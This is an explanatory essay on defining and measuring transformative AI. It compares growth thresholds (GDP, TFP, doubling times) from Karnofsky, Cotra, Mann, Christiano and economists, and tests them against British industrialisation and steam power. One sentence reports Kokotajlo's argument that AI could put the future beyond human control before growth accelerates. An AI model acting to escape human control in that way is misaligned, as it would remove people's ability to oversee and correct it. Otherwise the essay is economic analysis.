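# Defining and measuring transformative AI when economists disagree about what counts as transformation

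## What a threshold for transformation has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined the term this way in 2016, and forecasters, economists and AI companies have since attached various numbers to it. They need numbers because nobody can directly check whether a change resembles the Industrial Revolution. They have to operationalise the idea by choosing something observable to stand for it, then set a threshold, the value at which the change counts as transformative. AI has reopened an argument economists have had for some forty years over whether computers transformed the economy, and much of that argument has been about what to measure.

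### One month, two verdicts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the spacing of the prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within the week VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) grouped the result with several others in mathematics and physics and declared that "the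 threshold has clearly been crossed", in a sentence that does not specify which threshold.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis published the latest figures for national output five days after the proof. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent from July to September. An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual rise was about 1 per cent. Earlier quarters were slower. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives an annual rate of 0.2 per cent for the end of 2025, and the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 2.1 per cent for the start of 2026. The rate for the spring quarter was 2.2 per cent. Over the four quarters combined, the economy grew by about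 2.2 per cent, which is ordinary for a year.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the quarter ended seven weeks before the proof appeared, and a theorem has no market price anyway. But better timing would not remove the split. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but call growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. These views are consistent because what AI can do and what an economy produces are different variables.

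### The four choices

A threshold for transformation first has to specify which variable it measures. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal distinguish terms that describe outcomes, such as transformative AI, from terms that describe technology, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that forecasters often express the outcome as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

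AI companies and forecasters often define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work more cheaply than people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this mixes a claim about ability with the economics of deployment, since a fall in the price of computing could make a system qualify as AGI with no change in what it can do. A threshold such as "80 per cent of human tasks" must also specify which year's tasks it counts, because the tasks people do change over time. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people did in 1800, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, and people moved on to other tasks.

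A threshold also has to specify how large the change must be. One common answer is growth in real output of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set a much lower mark of 10 per cent growth for the world economy, or 5 per cent after inflation for the developed world. For comparison, The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* reports that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, even with mechanised farming, steam, electricity, computers and the internet. Total output also grows with population, so the gap to Nadella's 5 per cent is somewhat smaller than that figure suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a point that marks a sharp boundary,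 and would rather read many together. That approach suits a research programme, but a bet or a law still needs a specific number.

Even when everyone agrees on the number, whether a threshold has been met can depend on the place and period measured. Nadella needed two figures because he had two places in mind. China grew at close to 10 per cent a year for most of three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, so a 10 per cent threshold that any one country could meet would have little to do with new technology. US growth went from 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4 per cent in the second, fell to 0.2 per cent by the fourth, and was 4.3 per cent three quarters later. If a threshold of 4 or 5 per cent were tested on single quarters, the business cycle would determine whether it was met.

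The last choice is whether the effect must have happened or need only be possible, and this explains more of the disagreement than people tend to notice. Karnofsky's wording requires AI to have brought about the transition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and would, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. Some forecasters use a threshold of more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, and they too judge it by feasibility, not adoption. Under a feasibility definition, transformative AI could arrive in a laboratory years before any effect appeared in the national accounts.

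Moll has bet money on a claim that makes all four choices explicit. The claim is that real output per person (the variable) in the United States (the place) will grow by less than 15 per cent (the size) in every year through 2033 (the period). He wins or loses based on growth that has occurred.

### The basic measures

Real GDP is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. The total for all countries is gross world product. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew 6.2 per cent in current dollars. Rising prices accounted for almost two percentage points of that, leaving real growth of 4.3 per cent. Statisticians calculate real growth by chain-weighting, which means they average the growth of all goods, weighted by current shares of spending, and update the shares each period.

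Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), divides an index of real output by an index of the hours of all workers, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. Since the end of 2019, non-farm business output has grown by 2.7 per cent a year and hours by 0.4 per cent. Productivity has therefore grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent a year since 1947.

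Workers also produce more per hour when employers buy them more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth excludes this effect because it is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of national income. The added inputs then explain about 1.7 percentage points of growth (a third of 3 plus two-thirds of 1), and TFP growth is the remaining 1.3.

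Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay. Someone who would pay 40 dollars a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a monthly surplus of 40 dollars, none of which counts as consumer spending in GDP.

Time use is how people divide their day among paid work, housework, sleep, leisure and other activities. Researchers usually measure it with diaries. Measuring it doesn't require prices, and everyone's day has the same 24 hours.

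Another common term in this debate is "general-purpose technology", which describes technologies such as steam power and electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) give such technologies three characteristics: they spread widely, they prompt significant further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. They judge that AI appears to have all three. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI is transformative, because the term doesn't specify how large the economic effect must be. A technology that added half a percentage point to annual growth for twenty years could qualify, and it would leave the economy about 10 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

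### Growth rates and levels

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in size. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good approximation.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
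| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Moll and Imas advise working through such a table backwards, by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate. To multiply output by *M* in *T* years, an economy must grow at an annual rate of *M* to the power 1/*T*, minus one. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years therefore requires only 4.7 per cent growth a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per cent. They suspect that most people who start this way will forecast much lower growth than people who guess at a rate, and they conclude that growth of 4 to 5 per cent would already be massive.

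They add that growth will not rise suddenly, and a late start means it must then be much faster to reach a given level of output. If growth stays at the usual 2 per cent for the first five of those 15 years, it must average about 6.1 per cent over the other ten to double output, and nearly 25 per cent to multiply it by ten.

The exercise is a good check on careless claims, but it is limited as evidence, because a person who finds a hundredfold rise in 30 years absurd may only be reporting that nothing like it has happened before, which everyone in the debate already knows. It is more useful here for showing that an economy can meet a threshold for growth without meeting one for levels, and vice versa. If the economy grew 10 per cent for one year and then returned to 2 per cent growth, it would meet a 10 per cent growth threshold but be only 8 per cent larger than if it had grown steadily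 at 2 per cent. Fifteen years of 5 per cent growth would never meet that threshold, but would leave the economy 54 per cent larger than 2 per cent growth over the same period.

### Four tests for any measure

The Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence thinks output may not track what people mean by transformation. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports his view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. If he is right, a GDP threshold could go unmet in a world that its inhabitants would call unrecognisable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat social welfare as what ultimately matters, which includes health, happiness and meaning as well as consumption, so for them every economic indicator is at best a partial stand-in.

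A threshold has to be observable in time, but official figures arrive late and are then revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 per cent and raised it to 4.3 within a month. It raised its estimate for the previous quarter from 1.5 per cent to the 2.2 reported in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter rose from the 2.1 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4. Revisions of this size would not matter for a threshold of 30 per cent, but they could easily decide whether growth had passed a threshold of 5 per cent. Financial markets offer an earlier but less direct signal, because economists expect real interest rates to rise once investors believe that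 explosive growth is coming. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes investors as indifferent to Huang's declaration.

A threshold for transformation has to specify how to attribute a change to AI. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credits AI investment and consumer spending for the strong quarter. But statisticians count a new data centre as investment, so building one raises GDP (minus the value of imported chips) even if nobody later finds a good use for it. Growth from building AI is therefore poor evidence about growth from using it. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup in US productivity mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. And output per hour can rise for a while because firms run people and machines harder, so Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer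 Revolution*, prefers a series that removes that effect.

*Can both sides accept it beforehand?* *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that eight days before the proof was released, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any proof of this kind. He asked whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. Dozens of people compiled the code, the questions were answered within a day, and the proof held up.

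Those questions settled whether the proof was correct, but no such agreement existed on what it signifies. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the hypothesis the challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones the year before as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and asked for 10 per cent growth. High growth thresholds have the same problem. Someone who expects AI to lift US growth from 2 to 5 per cent, a change that Moll and Imas would themselves call massive, would lose a bet set at 15 per cent and has no reason to accept it as a test of whether AI transformed anything.

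## The main definitions of transformative AI and the numbers they imply

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution began as a way of deciding what to fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he asks whether anything in a given cause could match the most significant developments in history. His answer is usually no, but for AI he thought it might be yes. He therefore defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or "more significant than", the agricultural or industrial revolution.

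His definition doesn't specify a growth rate, place or deadline, and other writers have filled those gaps differently. In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to him a condition he didn't include, that the change take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. The addition matters because even a very large change needs no acceleration if it can take long enough. If world output keeps growing at about 3 per cent a year, it will be nineteen times larger in a century.

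Karnofsky conceded that his definition leaves "a great deal of room for judgment" and added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if any of these descriptions fits:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or earned more than half of world wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
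- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

He thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. When the AI appears, observers could check only the description about jobs, because they could not tell whether the AI had driven a transition until decades later. That description also specifies which year's tasks count. But the result can depend on whether one counts jobs or wages. Pay is much higher in rich countries, so half of the world's wages go to far fewer than half of its workers. AI that did only well-paid desk work could therefore meet the threshold for wages but not the one for jobs.

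By 2019 Open Philanthropy had found that most people misunderstood the rough definition. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. On the six measures of human well-being and power that he charts, the first Industrial Revolution had a far larger effect than anything else in recorded history, including the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. A change on the scale of the spread of electricity would therefore be too small to count as transformative.

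Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the impact need only have become more or less locked in by then, not have already happened. Ordinary economic growth in 2036 would therefore not prove the forecast wrong.

Later definitions are more specific. Some describe what AI can do, others what it would do if people used it fully, and others what it has done.

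### What AI can do

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. In the interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says this is because it concerns whether AI is objectively transforming society and the economy. The test he proposes measures ability. An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer chooses to hire it and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed what Mann calls the economic Turing test for that role. (Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, is whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person in conversation.) Mann would apply his test to a basket of jobs weighted by money, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. By his definition, transformative AI has arrived when machines pass for about half of the basket.

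This test is close to Karnofsky's condition on wages, but it relies on an employer's decision instead of an outside judgement about ability and cost. That is an improvement in one respect, because someone who has worked with an agent for three months knows how reliable it is as well as how it performs at its best. But a successful trial in one office doesn't show how many such machines the world has the chips to run. Mann adds that the exact threshold doesn't matter much, since machines that could pass the test for half of jobs, weighted by pay, would have massive effects on output and employment, though slowly, because institutions are slow to change. That is his prediction, and someone could accept the test but reject the prediction.

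Full automation is a much stricter standard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* share a definition in which unaided machines can perform "every economically valuable task better than humans". The definition adds that these machines would automate all human labour "if implemented", but this adds little, because machines that are better at every task could already replace people in all of them.

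Both papers also quote Karnofsky's sentence about the Industrial Revolution as if it described the same thing, but people cite it to support thresholds both below and above AGI. Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than AGI, so that AI that excelled in a few important fields could count. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets the threshold somewhat above AGI, because it also requires the AI to be useful throughout the economy.

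*Redistributive Policies* also expresses full automation mathematically. It treats the thinking that goes into production, *S*, as a combination of human cognitive work, *H*, and AI:

*S* = (β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω determines how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose β is one half and both inputs start at 1, so *S* is also 1, and then the amount of AI rises 10,000-fold while human work stays the same. If ω is −1, *S* only doubles, because every further piece of AI work needs human work to go with it. If ω is ½, *S* rises about 2,550-fold. AI is a tool when ω is negative. It becomes transformative when ω is positive for every essential task, so that production could continue with no human thought.

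This definition is the most exact, but it is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe ω for every essential task in an economy. It also doesn't specify a growth rate. Production needs machines as well as thought, so in this model computers and robots become the scarce input once AI can do all the thinking. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that output growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

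Karnofsky's later usage also comes closer to defining transformative AI by its abilities. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

### What AI would do if fully used

For her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition more measurable than a comparison with history. She defined it as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he argues that AI could put the future beyond human control before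 output accelerates.

Cotra took the factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution. World output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850. Multiplying present growth of about 3 per cent by ten gives 30 per cent, which is where many forecasters get the figure they now use for explosive growth.

Because the definition assumes that the software is used wherever it would be profitable, it describes what the software could do, whether or not economic growth has accelerated. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra describes systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. Profitable software can therefore qualify even if companies are slow to adopt it. Other obstacles are harder to classify. If chips are so scarce that running the software costs more than it earns, it doesn't qualify, even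 though a larger supply of chips would change that with no change to the software. A legal ban is harder still, because whether the software "would be" profitable depends on whether one assumes the ban is lifted.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also define the term by potential effects, but they divide it into three levels. They review earlier definitions, including "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and object that nobody has explained how much change is radical. All three of their levels require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because eliminating it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life.

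The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a widespread rise in productivity would be a sign of it. Radically transformative AI could also change the measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

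"Transformative" on its own therefore refers to electricity in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme and to the Industrial Revolution in Karnofsky's, which is the confusion Muehlhauser was trying to clear up. Their scheme at least lets people specify which they mean. Irreversibility is a weaker part of it, because a change can be irreversible but minor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves mention the QWERTY keyboard, a layout from the 1870s that typists are now very unlikely to abandon. A change can also be major before anyone knows whether it will last.

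They also see a problem with comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, because historians don't agree that any single technology caused it. It probably came from a cluster of technologies interacting with the rest of society. To match it, AI would have to cause on its own a change that steam power may not have caused on its own, unless AI also counts as a cluster. They think it's reasonable to count it as one because it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

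### What AI has done

The Gradient defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact. It argues that defining it by a fixed list of tasks is risky, because the list may omit some of the tasks that matter most in practice. This is a good objection to tests of ability, especially Karnofsky's, which fixed its list in 2016. Yet the essay accepts that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, while arguing that much faster growth will be very hard to achieve.

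The best-known threshold from economists concerns total factor productivity (TFP). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) require in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* that the AI increase TFP growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". They suggest this could happen through radically new goods and production processes, much more abundant cognitive labour, or new kinds of economic organisation. In their 2024 draft, they had listed several possible indicators and doubted that any had a sharp boundary.

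The phrase is imprecise. "At least 3 to 5" gives two numbers for a minimum, and increasing growth *by* three times the average would, read strictly, bring it *to* four times the average. The usual reading is that TFP growth must reach three to five times its historical rate. The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, don't always define transformative AI this way. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes how they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster than any human. This definition describes ability and includes no growth rate.

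AI researcher Paul Christiano's well-known test also depends on observed output, but it measures how fast the change happens. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that it will probably be slow. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world. To make "slow" testable, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds a companion prediction, that an eight-year doubling will come before the first two-year doubling, and reports that Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

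"Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly four times the 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas call massive. The Industrial Revolution was also slow by a version of this test. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

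Christiano's test can classify a steady process as a sudden one. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and points out that the AI part can grow for years before it is large enough to affect the total. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and its output quintuples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. After four years the whole economy is only 75 per cent larger, so no four-year doubling has occurred. In the fifth year it grows to almost two and a half times its size a year earlier. The takeoff is therefore fast by the test, although AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

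### One system under all three kinds of definition

The London Underground shows on a small scale that a technology can be capable of doing a job and still have little effect. The technology to replace its train drivers, wholly or partly, has existed for decades, as The Gradient notes, yet the drivers are still there and earn close to twice the national median. Using it would reduce the wage bill, but it has done little to change how the network runs.

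The same could happen with AI on a much larger scale. Imagine a system, finished in January 2028, that can do any job a person does at a computer, reliably and cheaply enough that employers would hire it. Suppose those jobs account for 55 per cent of world wages. The system passes Mann's test and meets Karnofsky's condition on wages as soon as it exists. Suppose also that it would raise world growth to 30 per cent a year if everyone who could profit from it used it. It then meets Cotra's definition too.

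Three years later, hospitals, banks and courts still need a licensed person to approve the AI's work. Most companies have not reorganised around it, and it does 3 per cent of the work it could do. World growth has risen from 3 to 3.5 per cent. TFP growth is far below three times its historical average, and world output is decades from doubling. On these facts, a forecast of transformative AI by 2030 would be right under a definition based on ability or potential but wrong under one based on effects.

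A milder change may already be happening. *Redistributive Policies* cites evidence that current models qualify as AGI, yet says AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. It suggests this is because adoption takes time, productivity often dips while companies adjust to a new technology, and companies have not yet made the other investments AI needs.

An AI system could also fail Mann's test and still be transformative by its effects. Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI to include systems that can't do most jobs but could analyse scientific papers, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

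Each approach has a practical drawback. Tests of ability give the earliest warning, which helps a grant-maker or government prepare, but they depend on a further argument about what the ability will lead to. Definitions based on effects need no such argument, but they may be met too late for anyone to prepare. Cotra's compromise is the hardest to check because nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if people used a system everywhere it was profitable. The answer has to come from an economic model, and two people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about the model.

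### The thresholds as growth rates

Most of the growth thresholds convert directly to annual rates. Mann gives world growth above 10 per cent a year as another sign that something extraordinary has happened.

The TFP threshold needs an extra step, because higher productivity also leads businesses to invest more, and the added capital raises output further. If capital earns a third of national income, output growth equals TFP growth, plus a third of the growth in capital, plus two-thirds of the growth in hours. In the long run capital tends to grow about as fast as output. Substituting one for the other gives:

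output growth = 1.5 × TFP growth + growth in hours

US TFP has grown by roughly 1 per cent a year since the Second World War, and hours have recently grown by 0.4 per cent. Those figures imply output growth of 1.9 per cent, which is close to the actual rate over the past year. Output growth would rise to 4.9 per cent if TFP growth tripled and to 7.9 per cent if TFP growth quintupled, though it would be lower at first, while businesses built up their capital.

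| Threshold | Output growth per year | Years to double | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present world growth, for comparison | 3% | 23 | – |
| TFP growth at 3 times the average, United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | about 5% | 14 | Observed effect |
| TFP growth at 5 times the average, United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | about 8% | 9 | Observed effect |
| World output doubles in eight years (Astral Codex Ten) | 9% | 8 | Observed effect |
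| World growth above 10 per cent (Mann) | 10% | 7 | Observed effect |
| World output doubles in four years (Christiano) | 19% | 4 | Observed effect |
| Output grows as fast as computing power (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 | Effect if fully used |
| Tenfold acceleration of world growth (Cotra) | 30% | 2.6 | Effect if fully used |
| World output doubles in one year (Christiano) | 100% | 1 | Observed effect |

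The two most cited definitions imply very different rates of growth. After ten years, an economy growing at 5 per cent a year is 1.6 times its original size, while one growing at 30 per cent is nearly 14 times its original size. Yet Cotra and the three economists all present their numbers as ways of making the same idea measurable.

Part of the gap arises because the two definitions start from different growth rates. Cotra multiplies the growth of total world output, which is about 3 per cent, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply US TFP growth, which is only about 1 per cent. Even if they had used Cotra's factor of ten, their threshold would imply output growth of about 15 per cent, half of hers. Their smaller multiple accounts for the rest. The choice between world and US growth also matters, because world growth includes population growth and poorer countries catching up. A tenfold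 increase in US growth from the past year's 2.2 per cent would bring it to 22 per cent.

The choice of a multiple is open to question. When world growth rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it became ten times as fast but rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Starting from growth of 3 per cent today, repeating the ratio gives 30 per cent and repeating the rise gives 3.9 per cent. The ratio better expresses how much faster life would change than people were used to. The rise in percentage points is closer to how economists usually describe a new technology's contribution. The historical record can't determine which one "comparable" should refer to.

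The range widens further if electricity is the standard, as it is for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level. Trend growth per person in the leading economy stayed below 3 per cent a year while electricity spread, so AI could meet that standard without growth leaving its historical range.

AI companies' scenarios can fall between these thresholds. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. The paper describes this scenario as well beyond most economists' estimates. The gain works out to about 7 per cent a year over four years, or about 9 per cent when ordinary growth of 2 per cent is included. Growth at Cotra's threshold would make the economy 186 per cent larger over the same period.

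## How steam and electricity score on the same measures

Comparisons of AI to the Industrial Revolution usually refer to Britain between about 1760 and 1830, the decades of James Watt's steam engine and the first cotton-spinning machines. Economic historians have estimated growth in those years closely enough to test it against the modern thresholds, and Britain falls short of nearly all of them.

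### Slow growth in the decades of invention

Until the 1980s, the standard figures showed a surge in British growth in the early nineteenth century. The economist Charles Feinstein calculated that output grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 1801 to 1831, and that TFP growth rose from 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 to 1.3 per cent afterwards. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then found two errors in the figures that Feinstein and others had relied on, as Antràs and Voth (2000) recount in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*. Earlier researchers had used the wrong price index to remove inflation and had given far too much weight to cotton, which was growing unusually fast.

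Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* cut the estimate of industrial growth by about a third. Slower growth implied a higher starting point, so Britain's industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice what people had assumed. By 1992 Crafts and Harley put total factor productivity growth at 0.1 per cent a year before 1801 and 0.35 per cent over the next three decades.

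Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the exercise with newer series for output and hours worked. The table gives his results in per cent a year. The last column, in percentage points, comes from his separate work on steam and covers the nearest available period.

| Period | Output | Output per hour | TFP | Steam's contribution to productivity growth |
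|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

In Britain, the first country to industrialise, output per hour grew hardly any faster in 1800–1830 than in 1700–1760. Growth in total output peaked at 2.4 per cent a year, which doubles an economy in about 29 years, far longer than the four years in Christiano's measure. That peak was less than four times the 1700–1760 rate, and a tenfold increase would have required growth of 6.7 per cent. World growth did eventually rise tenfold, and Cotra's threshold is based on that rise.

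The threshold proposed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, TFP growth of three to five times the historical average, gives a less stable answer. If the baseline is the average for 1760–1800, TFP growth over the next three decades was 6.5 times as high on Feinstein's figures, 3.5 times on those of Crafts and Harley, and 1.2 times on the 2019 figures. The same period therefore passes easily, passes narrowly or fails, depending on which estimates are used. Ratios are this sensitive when the baseline is close to zero. On the 2019 figures, Britain's TFP growth reached about three times the baseline only after 1830 and exceeded five times only after 1856.

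These numbers are rough, and Crafts calls the estimates of hours worked not very reliable. When he counted land as a separate input, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), TFP growth for 1800–1830 doubled to 0.38 per cent. But the rate for the preceding thirty years also rose, to 0.32 per cent, so there was still no surge.

Antràs and Voth checked the result with different data. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must receive the gain, so TFP growth should also appear as a rise in wages, rents and returns to capital relative to prices. Using those payments, they found that TFP growth was close to zero from 1770 to 1800 and accelerated somewhat after that. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) places the start of productivity growth much earlier, in 1600, and estimates a rate of 2 per cent a decade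 from then until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

Some historians reject the slow-growth view. Peter Temin argued that if only a few industries had advanced, Britain would have imported most other manufactured goods, but it exported them. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which a country can make progress in only a few industries and still export a broad range of goods. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson object to using growth as the measure, and argue that the revolutionary changes were in population growth, regional specialisation and the work of women and children. Their objection leaves the growth figures largely intact, but it suggests that someone looking for a revolution in 1800 would have found clearer evidence in where people lived and worked.

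### Steam's late contribution

*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) finds that steam added little to growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

The calculation has two parts. The first is the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. From 1800 to 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but engines accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of national income, so this part added less than 0.02 percentage points to growth a year. The second part is the saving from cheaper steam power, which Crafts puts at roughly zero in those decades because a horsepower cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830.

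The main reason for the delay was that water power remained cheaper for many users. By 1830 steam had only just caught up with water, with each supplying 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but the stronger boilers they needed were too expensive to be worthwhile for mills until the 1840s. By 1870 Britain had about two million horsepower of steam, at £8 per horsepower a year. Railways had an effect sooner, providing most of steam's contribution in 1830–1850, within twenty years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line.

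Growth accounting of this kind omits improvements that a technology prompts elsewhere. This could matter a lot for steam, although the famous textile machines were all first developed for other sources of power, and Crafts thinks the larger side-effects came after 1850. Counting those later effects would make steam's delay look longer. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual productivity growth than computers and communications equipment did in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

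### Three thousand years on one chart

Over a long enough period the same event looks enormous. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, charts six measures from 1000 BC to AD 2000:

- life expectancy at birth
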